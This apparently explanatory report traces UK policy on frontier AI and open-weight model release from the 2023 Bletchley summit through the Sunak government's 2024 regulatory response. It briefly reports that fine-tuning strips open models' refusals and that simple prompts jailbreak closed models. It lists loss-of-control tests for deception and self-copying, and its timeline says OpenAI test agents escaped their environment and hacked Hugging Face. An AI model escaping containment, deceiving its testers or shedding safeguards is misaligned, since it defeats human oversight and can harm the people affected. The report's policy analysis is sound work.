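# UK policy on frontier AI security and open models, from the Bletchley summit to the AI Opportunities Action Plan and after

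## What do "frontier AI" and "open release" mean, and who makes UK policy on them?

Frontier AI is the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write, program, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The government adopted the term in 2023, when it also hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and founded a public institute to test these models. Three prime ministers (Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham) have since had to weigh the technology's dangers against its economic promise. One difficulty throughout has been that some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can take a published model back.

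*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over thirty countries and international bodies, describes frontier AI as AI that "matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced AI". This standard rises as AI improves, and a model that met it in 2023 would not meet it now, so anyone who drafts a rule for frontier models has to decide how to recognise one.

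### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the parameters that define how the model behaves. A developer produces them by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program that gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the output. This takes enormous computing power, but copying the finished weights takes no more than copying any other large file.

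Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control. A customer sends a request over the internet, the company's computers run the model, and the customer gets only the answer. The company can log the request, refuse it, close the customer's account or quickly replace the model.

In this report, "open release" means that a developer posts a model's weights online, where anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. Such a model is called open-weight. For AI to be fully open source, the developer must also publish the code and enough information about the training for somebody else to rebuild the model. Few developers of powerful models do this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that people loosely call most publicly released frontier models "open source" although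 the developers have withheld the training data and the tools that processed it.

British ministers use "open source" loosely too, and the phrase can mean three different things. If a minister announces an "open-source AI tool" that sorts planning applications for councils, it may be ordinary software with public code that sends every application to a closed model on an American company's servers. It may be an open-weight model that the council has downloaded and runs on its own machines, with no way of knowing what went into its training. Or it may be a model whose weights, code and training information a university has published, so that another team could build the same model from scratch. The model's developer could switch it off only in the first case.

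### The arguments about open release

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer cannot undo an open release, though it can open a closed model at any time. After an open release, the developer also cannot see how people use the model, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source. If it fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only users who choose to install the new version, which criminals have no reason to do.

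Open release also weakens safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon. The developer can't monitor a model that runs on a user's own computer, and the user can leave out any filter. The weights still carry the trained refusals, but a user can undo these by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that this could be done in minutes with a few dozen examples. Only one person needs to do it once, because the altered copy can then circulate as freely as the original. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the damage. They also have little confidence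 in licences. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restricting open models, mainly because the same attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune. This objection is fair for any company that sells fine-tuning, but such a company can inspect the examples a customer uploads and cut the customer off, which no one can do with a copy on a private computer.

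Tse and colleagues add two other limits to the argument. They expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors rather than lone amateurs, because the largest models need so much computing power and expertise. They also leave loss of control (AI systems acting outside human oversight, with no ready way to stop them) off their list of risks, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A government may therefore be very worried about loss of control but have little to say about open models, or the reverse.

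The benefits of open release are as concrete as the risks. Researchers who hold the weights can test a developer's claims, look for bias and bugs, and study a model's internals in ways that a website or programming interface does not allow. Much safety research depends on that access. Cyber defenders can run a model on their own systems to find weaknesses or respond to a break-in without relying on an outside supplier. Small firms and universities can build on a model without paying to train one, and can adapt it to a minority language or specialised trade that a big company would ignore. A hospital can use a model without sending patient records off its premises, and can keep using it when the internet connection fails. A country that buys less of its AI from a few foreign companies is less exposed to changes in their prices or terms.

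Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, co-wrote the framework behind most of that list, which is a reason for some caution. But Concordia AI, which also co-wrote it, is a safety organisation, and Özcan and colleagues accept largely the same benefits even though they want developers to prove a powerful model safe before opening it. They add that the economic evidence is thin, because few people have measured the value of open models directly and the usual figures come from studies of open-source software and open science.

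Making policy is even harder for Britain because most of the relevant decisions happen abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, says that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, open and closed, outside British jurisdiction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders with the files. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that open distribution made it "impossible to be an isolated island".

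### Who decides, who advises and who scrutinises

Ministers make UK policy on frontier AI and open release. From February 2023 the lead department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created to give technology its own representative in cabinet. Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week and divided its work, as Ball (2026) recounts in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*.

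The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). According to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026), the enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, took AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while cyber security policy went to the culture department, which also covers football and museums. Narayan works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends cabinet, while Lord Vallance chairs a new AI Taskforce on overall strategy. Almost two months after the abolition, ministers admitted that a few policy areas still had no home. Ball worried that Burnham had spread AI policy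 so thinly that nobody would be able to grasp it. Burnham has since announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

Ministers can publish strategies, spend money and negotiate with companies, but they generally need Parliament to pass a law to impose new duties on developers. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), found that the government had introduced no such legislation for the most powerful models. A 2026 act lets ministers make some AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by October.

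The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of government. Its hundred or more technical experts test models before and after public release. Pre-release testing requires the developer's consent, which developers have often given. In 2026, AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). But AISI "is not a regulator", as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put it, and cannot make a company hand over, delay or change a model. It can tell ministers what it has found, as its directors did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

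The intelligence agencies also brief ministers, and their heads sometimes warn the public, but they do not decide which models a company may release. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, collects foreign communications and helps to protect British ones. Its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), publishes guidance and receives reports of attacks. MI5 deals with threats to national security inside the country, and MI6 gathers intelligence overseas.

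Select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs, scrutinise policy by calling witnesses, publishing evidence and making recommendations. The government normally has two months to reply, as it did to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, but it need not agree. Two Commons committees matter most here. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still exists, although the department it was set up to scrutinise no longer does. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, scrutinises the enlarged business department. The Liaison Committee also questions the prime minister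 in person.

### Main events, November 2023 to December 2026

- **November 2023:** Sunak's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit and launched the AI Safety Institute.
- **May 2024:** Governments met again at a summit in Seoul.
- **July 2024:** Labour won the general election and Starmer became prime minister. His government's first King's Speech, as Rough records, repeated a manifesto promise to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, the origin of the "frontier AI bill".
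- **13 January 2025:** The government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford.
- **February 2025:** The UK and the United States stayed off the list of signatories to the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.
- **20 July 2026:** Burnham took office and within days abolished DSIT.
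- **July 2026:** AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **13 October 2026:** Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons.
- **18 November 2026:** The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on AI safety and security.
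- **30 November 2026:** Burnham told the Liaison Committee that humans must keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out his plans for an international agreement and gave 9 December as the date for a National Cyber Action Plan.

On 29 January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to Onwurah about the government's new "AI blueprint to accelerate growth" and enclosed the first International AI Safety Report with the letter. This is an early hint that the common account of these years is too simple. In that account, security concerns faded after Bletchley as growth took over, and came back only when events forced the government to return to them. The concerns may have faded, in which case we would expect officials to have stopped testing for the dangers and warning about them. They may instead have moved from the department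 that wrote AI strategy to AISI and the intelligence agencies. Or the government may have remained about as concerned as before, and dropped the concerns only from its public plans and speeches.

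## What did the UK government warn about open release in 2023?

In October 2023 the UK government warned that nobody can recall a model once it has been released openly, and suggested that developers consider this before releasing one. It did not propose to stop them. Naming a risk asks nothing of developers, and advising caution still leaves the decision to them. A restriction, such as a ban, a licence or a legal duty to pass a test, takes that decision away. Anyone who remembers the 2023 warnings as a plan to restrict open models will greatly overestimate how far the government later retreated.

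### The debate before the October papers

The debate over open models had become public that summer. In July 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the weights of Llama 2, a language model that almost any business could use for free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that openness improved safety because more people could find and fix problems. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that such models were in many ways "quite stupid" and a long way from any AI that might escape human control.

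The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then chaired by the Conservative MP Greg Clark, published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August. It listed twelve challenges of governing AI, including an "open-source challenge". The committee wrote that requiring developers to make their code public might promote transparency and innovation, while letting them keep it private might concentrate market power but make it easier to regulate harms dependably. This describes the trade-off fairly, but it compares compulsory openness with the freedom to stay closed, and neither would stop a developer from publishing a model. The committee also urged the government to include a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, partly because it feared that other countries' rules would become the standard if Britain waited.

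In September the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, published its first review of the industry, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). The CMA thought open models could help smaller firms compete, and one of its proposed principles for the market was a lasting variety of open and closed business models. So one public body saw open release as a protection against monopoly a month before others listed it among the security risks. DSIT knew about the CMA's work, because it reproduced one of the review's diagrams in its October paper.

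*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, argued that some very capable models might soon pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing them. It said developers should not open-source such models, at least initially, and should find other ways to share them. DSIT later thanked the centre for contributing to its guidance for developers. The guidance contains much the same worries but does not advise developers against open-sourcing these models.

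### Four official papers

In the last week of October 2023 the government published four papers that dealt with open release. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from DSIT, surveyed what the leading models could do and what harm they might cause. An annex, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, assessed threats over roughly the next eighteen months. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, looked further ahead in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. On 27 October DSIT also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of safety practices that developers could adopt.

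| Paper | Author | Stated use of intelligence material | Time horizon | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI* | DSIT | None | None given for open release | Plain statements without probabilities |
| *Safety and security risks* | The government, with no department named | "Intelligence assessments", among other sources | To 2025 | Set phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities |
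| *Future risks* | Government Office for Science | None, though officials from GCHQ and the NCSC contributed | The next few years, with scenarios for 2030 | Similar phrases for trends, no probabilities for the scenarios |
| *Emerging processes* | DSIT | None | None | None, as it lists practices and makes no forecast |

DSIT and the Government Office for Science both stated that their risk papers were not government policy. This disclaimer is common and doesn't make the warnings insincere, but it allowed ministers to publish the papers without promising to act on them.

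### Why a release cannot be undone

In *Frontier AI*, DSIT discussed open release in a passage about how hard it is to track how people use AI. It said that an open release is permanent, that removing the safety features was already fairly cheap, and that probably nobody would notice if people ran such a model privately.

Elsewhere in the paper, DSIT described two things that make the problem worse, although it did not connect them with open release. Users often found abilities in a model that its developer's tests had missed, and anyone with access to a trained model could improve it cheaply with better prompts, extra tools or a little more training. A developer might therefore test a model honestly, find nothing alarming, publish it, and learn a year later that somebody had made it dangerous, when all the developer could do was warn people.

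DSIT's discussion paper also gave reasons not to assume closed models are safe. Researchers had trained an open model, Alpaca, on answers from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5, giving it some of GPT-3.5's abilities without the same safety features. Thieves might steal a closed model, and DSIT thought developers would need to invest much more in security to stop the best-resourced attackers. Simple wording tricks often got closed models to answer harmful requests. A closed model offered as an online service also takes less skill and equipment to use than a model run on one's own computer, so a would-be criminal without much expertise might find it more useful. DSIT called open release "essential for innovation" and for AI safety research.

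These are good points about closed models, but most of them concern failures that a company can at least try to correct. For example, it can block a trick of wording once it discovers it. Theft is different because the company cannot recall the stolen copy, just as it cannot recall a model it has released openly.

The paper also warned more specifically about the specialised AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and other biological agents. DSIT noted that developers often open-sourced these tools, which made safeguards hard to apply. General-purpose models might make the tools easier for non-specialists to use, so the danger might come from a closed chatbot combined with a small open program that is not frontier AI. DSIT added that experts disagreed about how much AI would increase biological risk, and that studies had not yet shown whether the models helped people more than an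 ordinary web search.

### How likely and how soon?

*Safety and security risks* is the only one of the four papers with forecasts precise enough to check. It used a fixed probability scale, on which "almost certain" means 95 to 100 per cent and "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 per cent. It said that open models were spreading generative AI quickly by lowering the barriers to developing it, but had mostly trailed the frontier so far. It forecast that open models would almost certainly improve, but were highly unlikely to be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025.

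On the paper's scale, this left at least a one in ten chance that an open model would overtake the leading commercial ones within about two years. That did not happen, so the forecast was right. The AI Security Institute later put open models around four to eight months behind closed ones, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a gap of a few months gives a government little time to prepare for abilities it has just seen in a closed model.

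The officials were much less exact about the danger. They wrote that the spread of open models had "global safety and security implications", especially if a model lacked effective safeguards, but they gave no probability for this and described no attack that depended on open weights. The assessment devotes only one numbered paragraph to open release. Their confident predictions were about generative AI as a whole. They thought it would almost certainly let less skilled people carry out attacks that had been beyond them, and that criminals would very probably use it for more frequent and sophisticated fraud. They thought it unlikely that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, and almost certain that terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks would still struggle to get materials.

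Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that the government had published "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", but the annex lists a broader set of sources: intelligence assessments, research, expert insight and "open source", in the older sense of publicly available information. It does not state which judgements rest on which sources, so nobody outside government can tell whether any intelligence lay behind the paragraph on open models. Most of what that paragraph contains was common knowledge among AI researchers at the time.

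If open models trailed the best closed ones, as the forecast suggested, most of them were not frontier AI under the government's own definition. A diagram in DSIT's *Frontier AI* placed general-purpose models below the frontier outside the summit's scope. The summit might therefore not cover an open model that was a year behind the leaders but still quite capable of helping a criminal. The Government Office for Science also expected open models to improve "behind the Frontier", where they would pose "different regulatory challenges". Yet it listed Meta among the few companies able to build frontier models, and Meta was publishing the weights of its main models.

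### The Government Office for Science weighs both sides

*Future risks* contains the fullest official comparison of open and closed models in 2023. The Government Office for Science consulted more than fifty experts for it between April and September. The office accepted that giving many people access to a model made misuse more likely. It also noted that open release makes regulation harder, because a rule would have to cover many more people and organisations. A regulator can inspect three or four companies, but not everyone who has downloaded and altered a model.

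But it also recognised the value of outside scrutiny and adaptation. A market with only a few closed models might offer criminals fewer openings, but an undetected flaw in one model could spread to every product built on it. A handful of companies would also hold a great deal of power, and the office thought this might be worse if they had too much influence over their own regulation.

This last concern applied to the paper's own sources. The office thanked seven people from Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stability AI, which released open image models, had one representative on the list and Meta had none. The acknowledgements do not show that the closed companies shaped the conclusions, and the paper is sceptical about them in places, warning that many of the experts who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial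 interest in it. Still, an advocate of open models could reasonably have asked for more representation.

Most of the experts doubted that open models would catch up with those of the leading companies, which had more money, data and computing power. But the office cautioned that someone might find a way to get similar performance from much less computing power, and that Meta could afford to compete at the frontier while continuing to publish its models.

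### Open models in the 2030 scenarios

The office also wrote five scenarios for 2030, and open models feature heavily in two of them. In "Unpredictable advanced AI", well-known developers leave the big companies for open-source projects because they dislike the concentration of power. In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine several AI systems into agents that can plan and carry out complicated tasks on their own, and release them with few safeguards. Within weeks, a few early users have caused serious damage, some of it by accident, while others have put the agents to very good use. Attacks on infrastructure and public services become more frequent and severe, and by 2030 the intelligence services are becoming aware of terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with the new tools. Academics also use the tools to make a rapid series of scientific discoveries. The office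 listed the difficulty of holding open-source developers to account across borders as a main policy problem.

The "AI 'Wild West'" scenario has weaker models but far more suppliers. Large companies, start-ups and open-source developers compete, and authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. Criminals use AI for fraud on such a scale that the authorities struggle to cope. The trouble comes from the number and variety of systems, and open models are only one source of it.

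The remaining scenarios make it hard to use the paper as a case against openness. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", the most frightening system is closed. A large company sells access to what it calls artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) but keeps the weights private. Its testers can't be sure it isn't deceiving them, and open-source developers are far from matching it. In another scenario, large companies tightly control AI that works much as its operators expect but puts many people out of work. In the fifth, AI disappoints its investors.

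The office assigned no probabilities to these scenarios and called none of them a prediction. It had deliberately left out new government interventions so that policymakers could test their own ideas against each one, so every scenario was bound to go fairly badly. The first scenario shows that officials had considered a severe accident with open models in some detail, but not that they expected one.

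### What the government advised developers to do

In *Emerging processes*, DSIT suggested precautions as well as naming risks. It described open-sourcing as an "irreversible" form of deployment and suggested that companies first release models on a small scale, or in ways they could reverse, so that they could notice harm while there was still time to limit it. It asked them to consider the risks of open-sourcing in particular, for much the same reasons as in its discussion paper, but added that the benefits to researchers might in some cases outweigh these risks.

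DSIT also suggested that outside evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model and should receive a version without its safety measures. This matters for open models because testing only the version the developer meant to publish would reveal little about what a stranger could turn it into. DSIT's section on misuse was written for companies that run models on their own servers. It recommended filters, identity checks, bans for suspicious users and the rapid withdrawal of a model in an emergency. DSIT admitted that many of these measures were unavailable to a company that had published the weights, and that such a company could do little more than try to enforce its licence.

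A company that followed all of this would first offer a new model through its own servers and watch how people used it. It would also let outsiders remove the model's safeguards and retrain it before deciding whether to publish the weights. The procedure is sensible, and some powerful models would probably fail it.

Companies did not have to follow this advice. DSIT wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that readers should not take the document as policy that companies must enact. It set no capability threshold above which a developer should keep a model closed. It wanted companies to set such thresholds themselves, ideally after consulting outsiders, and to prepare to pause if they reached one without the right protections. A company that believed its open model was harmless could therefore publish it and truthfully say it had considered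 the risks.

### Sunak's speech

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society on 26 October, the day before DSIT published this menu. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help terrorists and criminals, but he did not mention open models in the speech. In the most unlikely and extreme cases, he said, humanity might lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over that, but said leaders had a duty to take it seriously when so many of AI's developers were worried.

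He also said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", as a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would instead learn to test AI itself, and he announced the AI Safety Institute to do this. The day before, the Government Office for Science had listed firmer options in a paper that was not policy, such as requiring developers to report the training of large models or to carry out safety assessments. Those duties could have applied to both open and closed developers. Ministers returned to the question of binding rules in their regulatory response of February 2024.

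Sunak said that leading companies had already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models, and he wanted governments and companies to make sure that AI systems were safe before release. This approach suits a company that keeps its model closed and can keep adjusting it after the testers report. Officials can download and test an open model once it is public, but by then everyone else can download it too. Sunak's plan could deal with open models only if their developers gave officials access before release, and he did not say what would happen if they didn't.

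### The case for openness

On 31 October, the day before the summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023). Its more than seventy initial signatories included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They warned that rushing into the wrong regulation might leave power with a few companies and damage competition. They wanted more independent research, better tools for regulators and lower barriers for new developers.

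Two days earlier, LeCun had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would give control of AI to a small number of companies. He said this would be the real catastrophe.

No British paper had proposed what the signatories were attacking. DSIT and the Government Office for Science had both described the benefits of open models, and the office had raised the same worry about closed companies influencing their regulators. The disagreement was narrower than the language suggests, and much of it was about present versus future models. Clegg was talking about the models of 2023, which British officials largely agreed were of limited use to a terrorist. Seger and colleagues were worried about models that did not exist yet, which were also the subject of the 2030 scenarios. Someone could consistently think that Meta was right to publish Llama 2 but should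 not publish a model five years more advanced.

They also disagreed about whether experience with ordinary software carries over to AI. Public scrutiny helps developers fix many of the faults in an AI model, such as bias or poor answers in a particular language, but it doesn't help when the model's abilities are the problem, because criminals can keep using the old version. The joint statement doesn't resolve this problem. However, those who wanted to hold powerful models back could not yet say at what point a model became too dangerous to publish, and a mistake would seriously harm researchers and small companies.

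### What the summit recorded

*The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* (2023), agreed to by 28 countries and the European Union, does not mention open models, open source or the release of weights. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cyber security and biotechnology, and said the developers of these models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. On that reading, Meta was as responsible as OpenAI, but the Declaration gave neither company instructions on how to release a model.

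The most direct warning is in the summaries of the first day's roundtables in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). At a session on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, participants recognised that open models helped with transparency and research. But they noted that it was "impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released", which particularly concerned them because of the potential for misuse. They called for an open discussion to balance the risks and benefits, which suggests that they had not agreed on the balance.

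Other groups went no further on open release. A roundtable on what national governments should do had both licensing and open-source models on its agenda, but its summary contains no conclusion about either. Another group noted that open models could quickly spread between countries. The scientists' session, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, concluded that people needed to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and that the size of a model mattered. Participants in the session on loss of control raised the strongest restriction in the summaries, a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development, but they were not talking about open release. The UK published all of these summaries as chair of the summit and stated that they were not its own policy.

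On 2 November the UK government issued its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which called the Declaration a landmark agreement and evidence of a "shared consensus" on the opportunities and risks of AI. That consensus covered the need to work together on frontier safety, but not whether anyone should keep a powerful model closed.

The same day, leaders and companies met to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those that recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. Mistral, a French company, had published its first open model in September. The timing of any test would matter more for Meta and Mistral than for the others, because a test after publication would come too late.

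## What did the Sunak government do with the warnings after Bletchley?

In the eight months after Bletchley, Sunak's government built up its ability to study dangerous models and put off any law about them. In February 2024 it went further than the October papers by asking whether developers should have to keep some models closed, but it lost the July election before answering.

### How a taskforce became an institute

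The AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a broader purpose. The government announced the Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage people to adopt safe models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June. By AISI's account, DSIT had one AI researcher when he arrived. The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became AISI on 2 November, the last day of the summit. By May 2024 it had more than thirty technical researchers.

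DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out a plan to divide the taskforce's work. AISI would continue the safety research and testing, while the department would keep the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the British AI industry. Separate teams would handle safety and promotion, so ministers could later put much more emphasis on one without closing the other.

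DSIT told AISI to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. AISI would test advanced systems, do its own safety research and pass on what it learned to ministers, regulators, companies and other governments. Its first tests would cover four areas:

- how much a model could help somebody commit cyber crime or make a weapon
- harm to society, such as bias and manipulation
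- how well a model's safeguards stood up to attack
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself

DSIT argued that a public body had to do some of this work because tests related to national security require secret knowledge. Most testing of the leading models also took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results.

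The department said that AISI would not declare any system safe, that its tests had no pass mark, and that it would take no responsibility for release decisions.

### Access by agreement

The leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models earlier in 2023, and DSIT wrote that it would "seek" the same for the AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI's *Fourth progress report* says that companies including Meta also agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations.

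Sunak said that the public would no longer have to rely on companies "marking their own homework". But the agreement was voluntary, as The Independent reported, so a company could still refuse outside checks. Sunak accepted that binding requirements would probably be necessary one day, but he chose a voluntary deal because it was quicker than passing a law.

DSIT included open-source systems in AISI's remit. If a company gives AISI a copy of a model before publishing its weights, AISI can remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model to find out what a determined stranger could do with it. If the model is good at helping people make a pathogen, AISI can tell the company, which might delay the release, retrain the model without the dangerous material or keep it closed. No law would stop the company from publishing the weights anyway.

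If the company refuses access, AISI has to wait for the release, after which it can run any tests it likes without permission. If the results are bad, it can warn ministers, the police and the NCSC, but by then it can mainly help people prepare for the damage.

### The February 2024 policy

In March 2023 the government had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, each applying five general principles in its own field. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the formal response to consultation on the white paper, conceded that this arrangement might not work for the most capable models. A flaw in one general-purpose model might cause harm in both healthcare and recruitment, and the company that built it did not fall clearly within any single regulator's remit. The response, which technology secretary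 Michelle Donelan presented to Parliament, was a statement of government policy, unlike the October risk papers.

In its passage on open release, DSIT said openness had on the whole been good for innovation, transparency and accountability, and would remain critical to scientific progress. But it also saw "an emerging consensus on the need to explore" testing and risk assessment before the release of the most powerful systems, including open ones. The results might affect how a developer could release a model and what precautions it had to take first. DSIT promised to work with open-source developers on targeted policies that would do as little harm as possible to useful open projects.

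This passage is milder than the October language. It does not repeat the warning that an open release is permanent, and a consensus on the need to explore testing doesn't commit anyone to carrying it out. But DSIT went further in its list of questions for future policy, asking whether certain capabilities should "trigger controls on open release", who might suffer as a result, and how to set the thresholds. The government was now considering whether to set a threshold for companies, after suggesting in October that they set their own.

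Any new duties would apply to the few companies that developed the most powerful general-purpose models. DSIT thought it could identify these models by the computing power that went into training them, together with tests of what they could do. The duties might include disclosing information about training data, managing risks and meeting standards of corporate governance. Before it would legislate, however, the government wanted to be satisfied that:

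- existing measures no longer dealt adequately with the risks
- it had found targeted measures that would reduce them
- it could not rely on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers were not enough
- the new duties would reduce the risks significantly without unduly discouraging innovation and competition

These conditions are reasonable for any law, but together they are hard to meet. Most of the evidence for the first and third would have to come from AISI, which needed the companies' cooperation to gather it. One uncooperative open developer might be enough to meet the third condition, because it covers "all relevant parties".

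DSIT's main reason for waiting was the one Sunak had given in October, that the government did not yet understand the technology well enough. A law passed too early might miss the real dangers, go out of date or stifle useful work. DSIT also said that every country would eventually need legislation, that companies' commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary agreements would become much harder to manage if more firms learned to build powerful models.

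The case for waiting is strong when a mistake can be corrected. If a closed chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, ministers can study the problem and write a better rule while the company fixes the model. The case is much weaker for open release, because the proof that voluntary measures have failed might be a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. DSIT had made this point to developers in October, when it suggested that they try reversible forms of release first, but it did not apply the same reasoning to its own timetable. Still, open models mostly trailed the best closed ones in early 2024, so DSIT could reasonably think it had some time.

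DSIT promised to consult experts on open release in the summer of 2024 and to publish an update on duties for developers by the end of the year.

### What the Lords advised

A few days earlier, Parliament had given ministers rather different advice. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative Baroness Stowell, published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) on 2 February. The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and tried to look three years ahead.

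The peers thought language models would mostly make existing crimes easier and cheaper over those three years. They expected effects between "minor" and "moderate" on the scale used in the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies. A moderate event on that scale kills up to 200 people or costs hundreds of millions of pounds. They were most worried about cyber attacks, terrorism, disinformation and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

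Downloadable models already played a part in some of this. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the online forum 4chan, users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded takedown notices. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images online, said that offenders could download legal software and make such images offline "with no opportunity for detection". These cases did not involve frontier AI, so a rule covering only the most powerful models would have missed them.

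The committee thought a catastrophe, defined as more than a thousand deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, was unlikely within three years. It would not rule one out, partly because open models were spreading. It thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that scientists had agreed warning signs for pandemics but none for a catastrophe caused by AI. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked AISI to deal with it immediately.

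The peers asked ministers not to take sides on open models. They thought the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models was a credible security risk, but that a complete ban would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". They recommended that AISI find ways to identify and track models after release, and review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of certain types of model. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told them the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could be frozen at their current level, but that he was worried about the next generation.

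The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was less worried than Sunak about the worst dangers but wanted much firmer action. It proposed compulsory safety tests for high-risk models, with powers to suspend releases, recall models or order websites to take them down. It called long-term reliance on voluntary agreements naive. The upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023 had shown that a company's leaders could change overnight, and Camrose acknowledged that Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies.

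### The warning about capture

The peers also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own interest. This might happen through lobbying, or because officials who know little about AI depend on the industry for advice. A safety test that Google could easily afford, for example, might ruin a small open-source developer.

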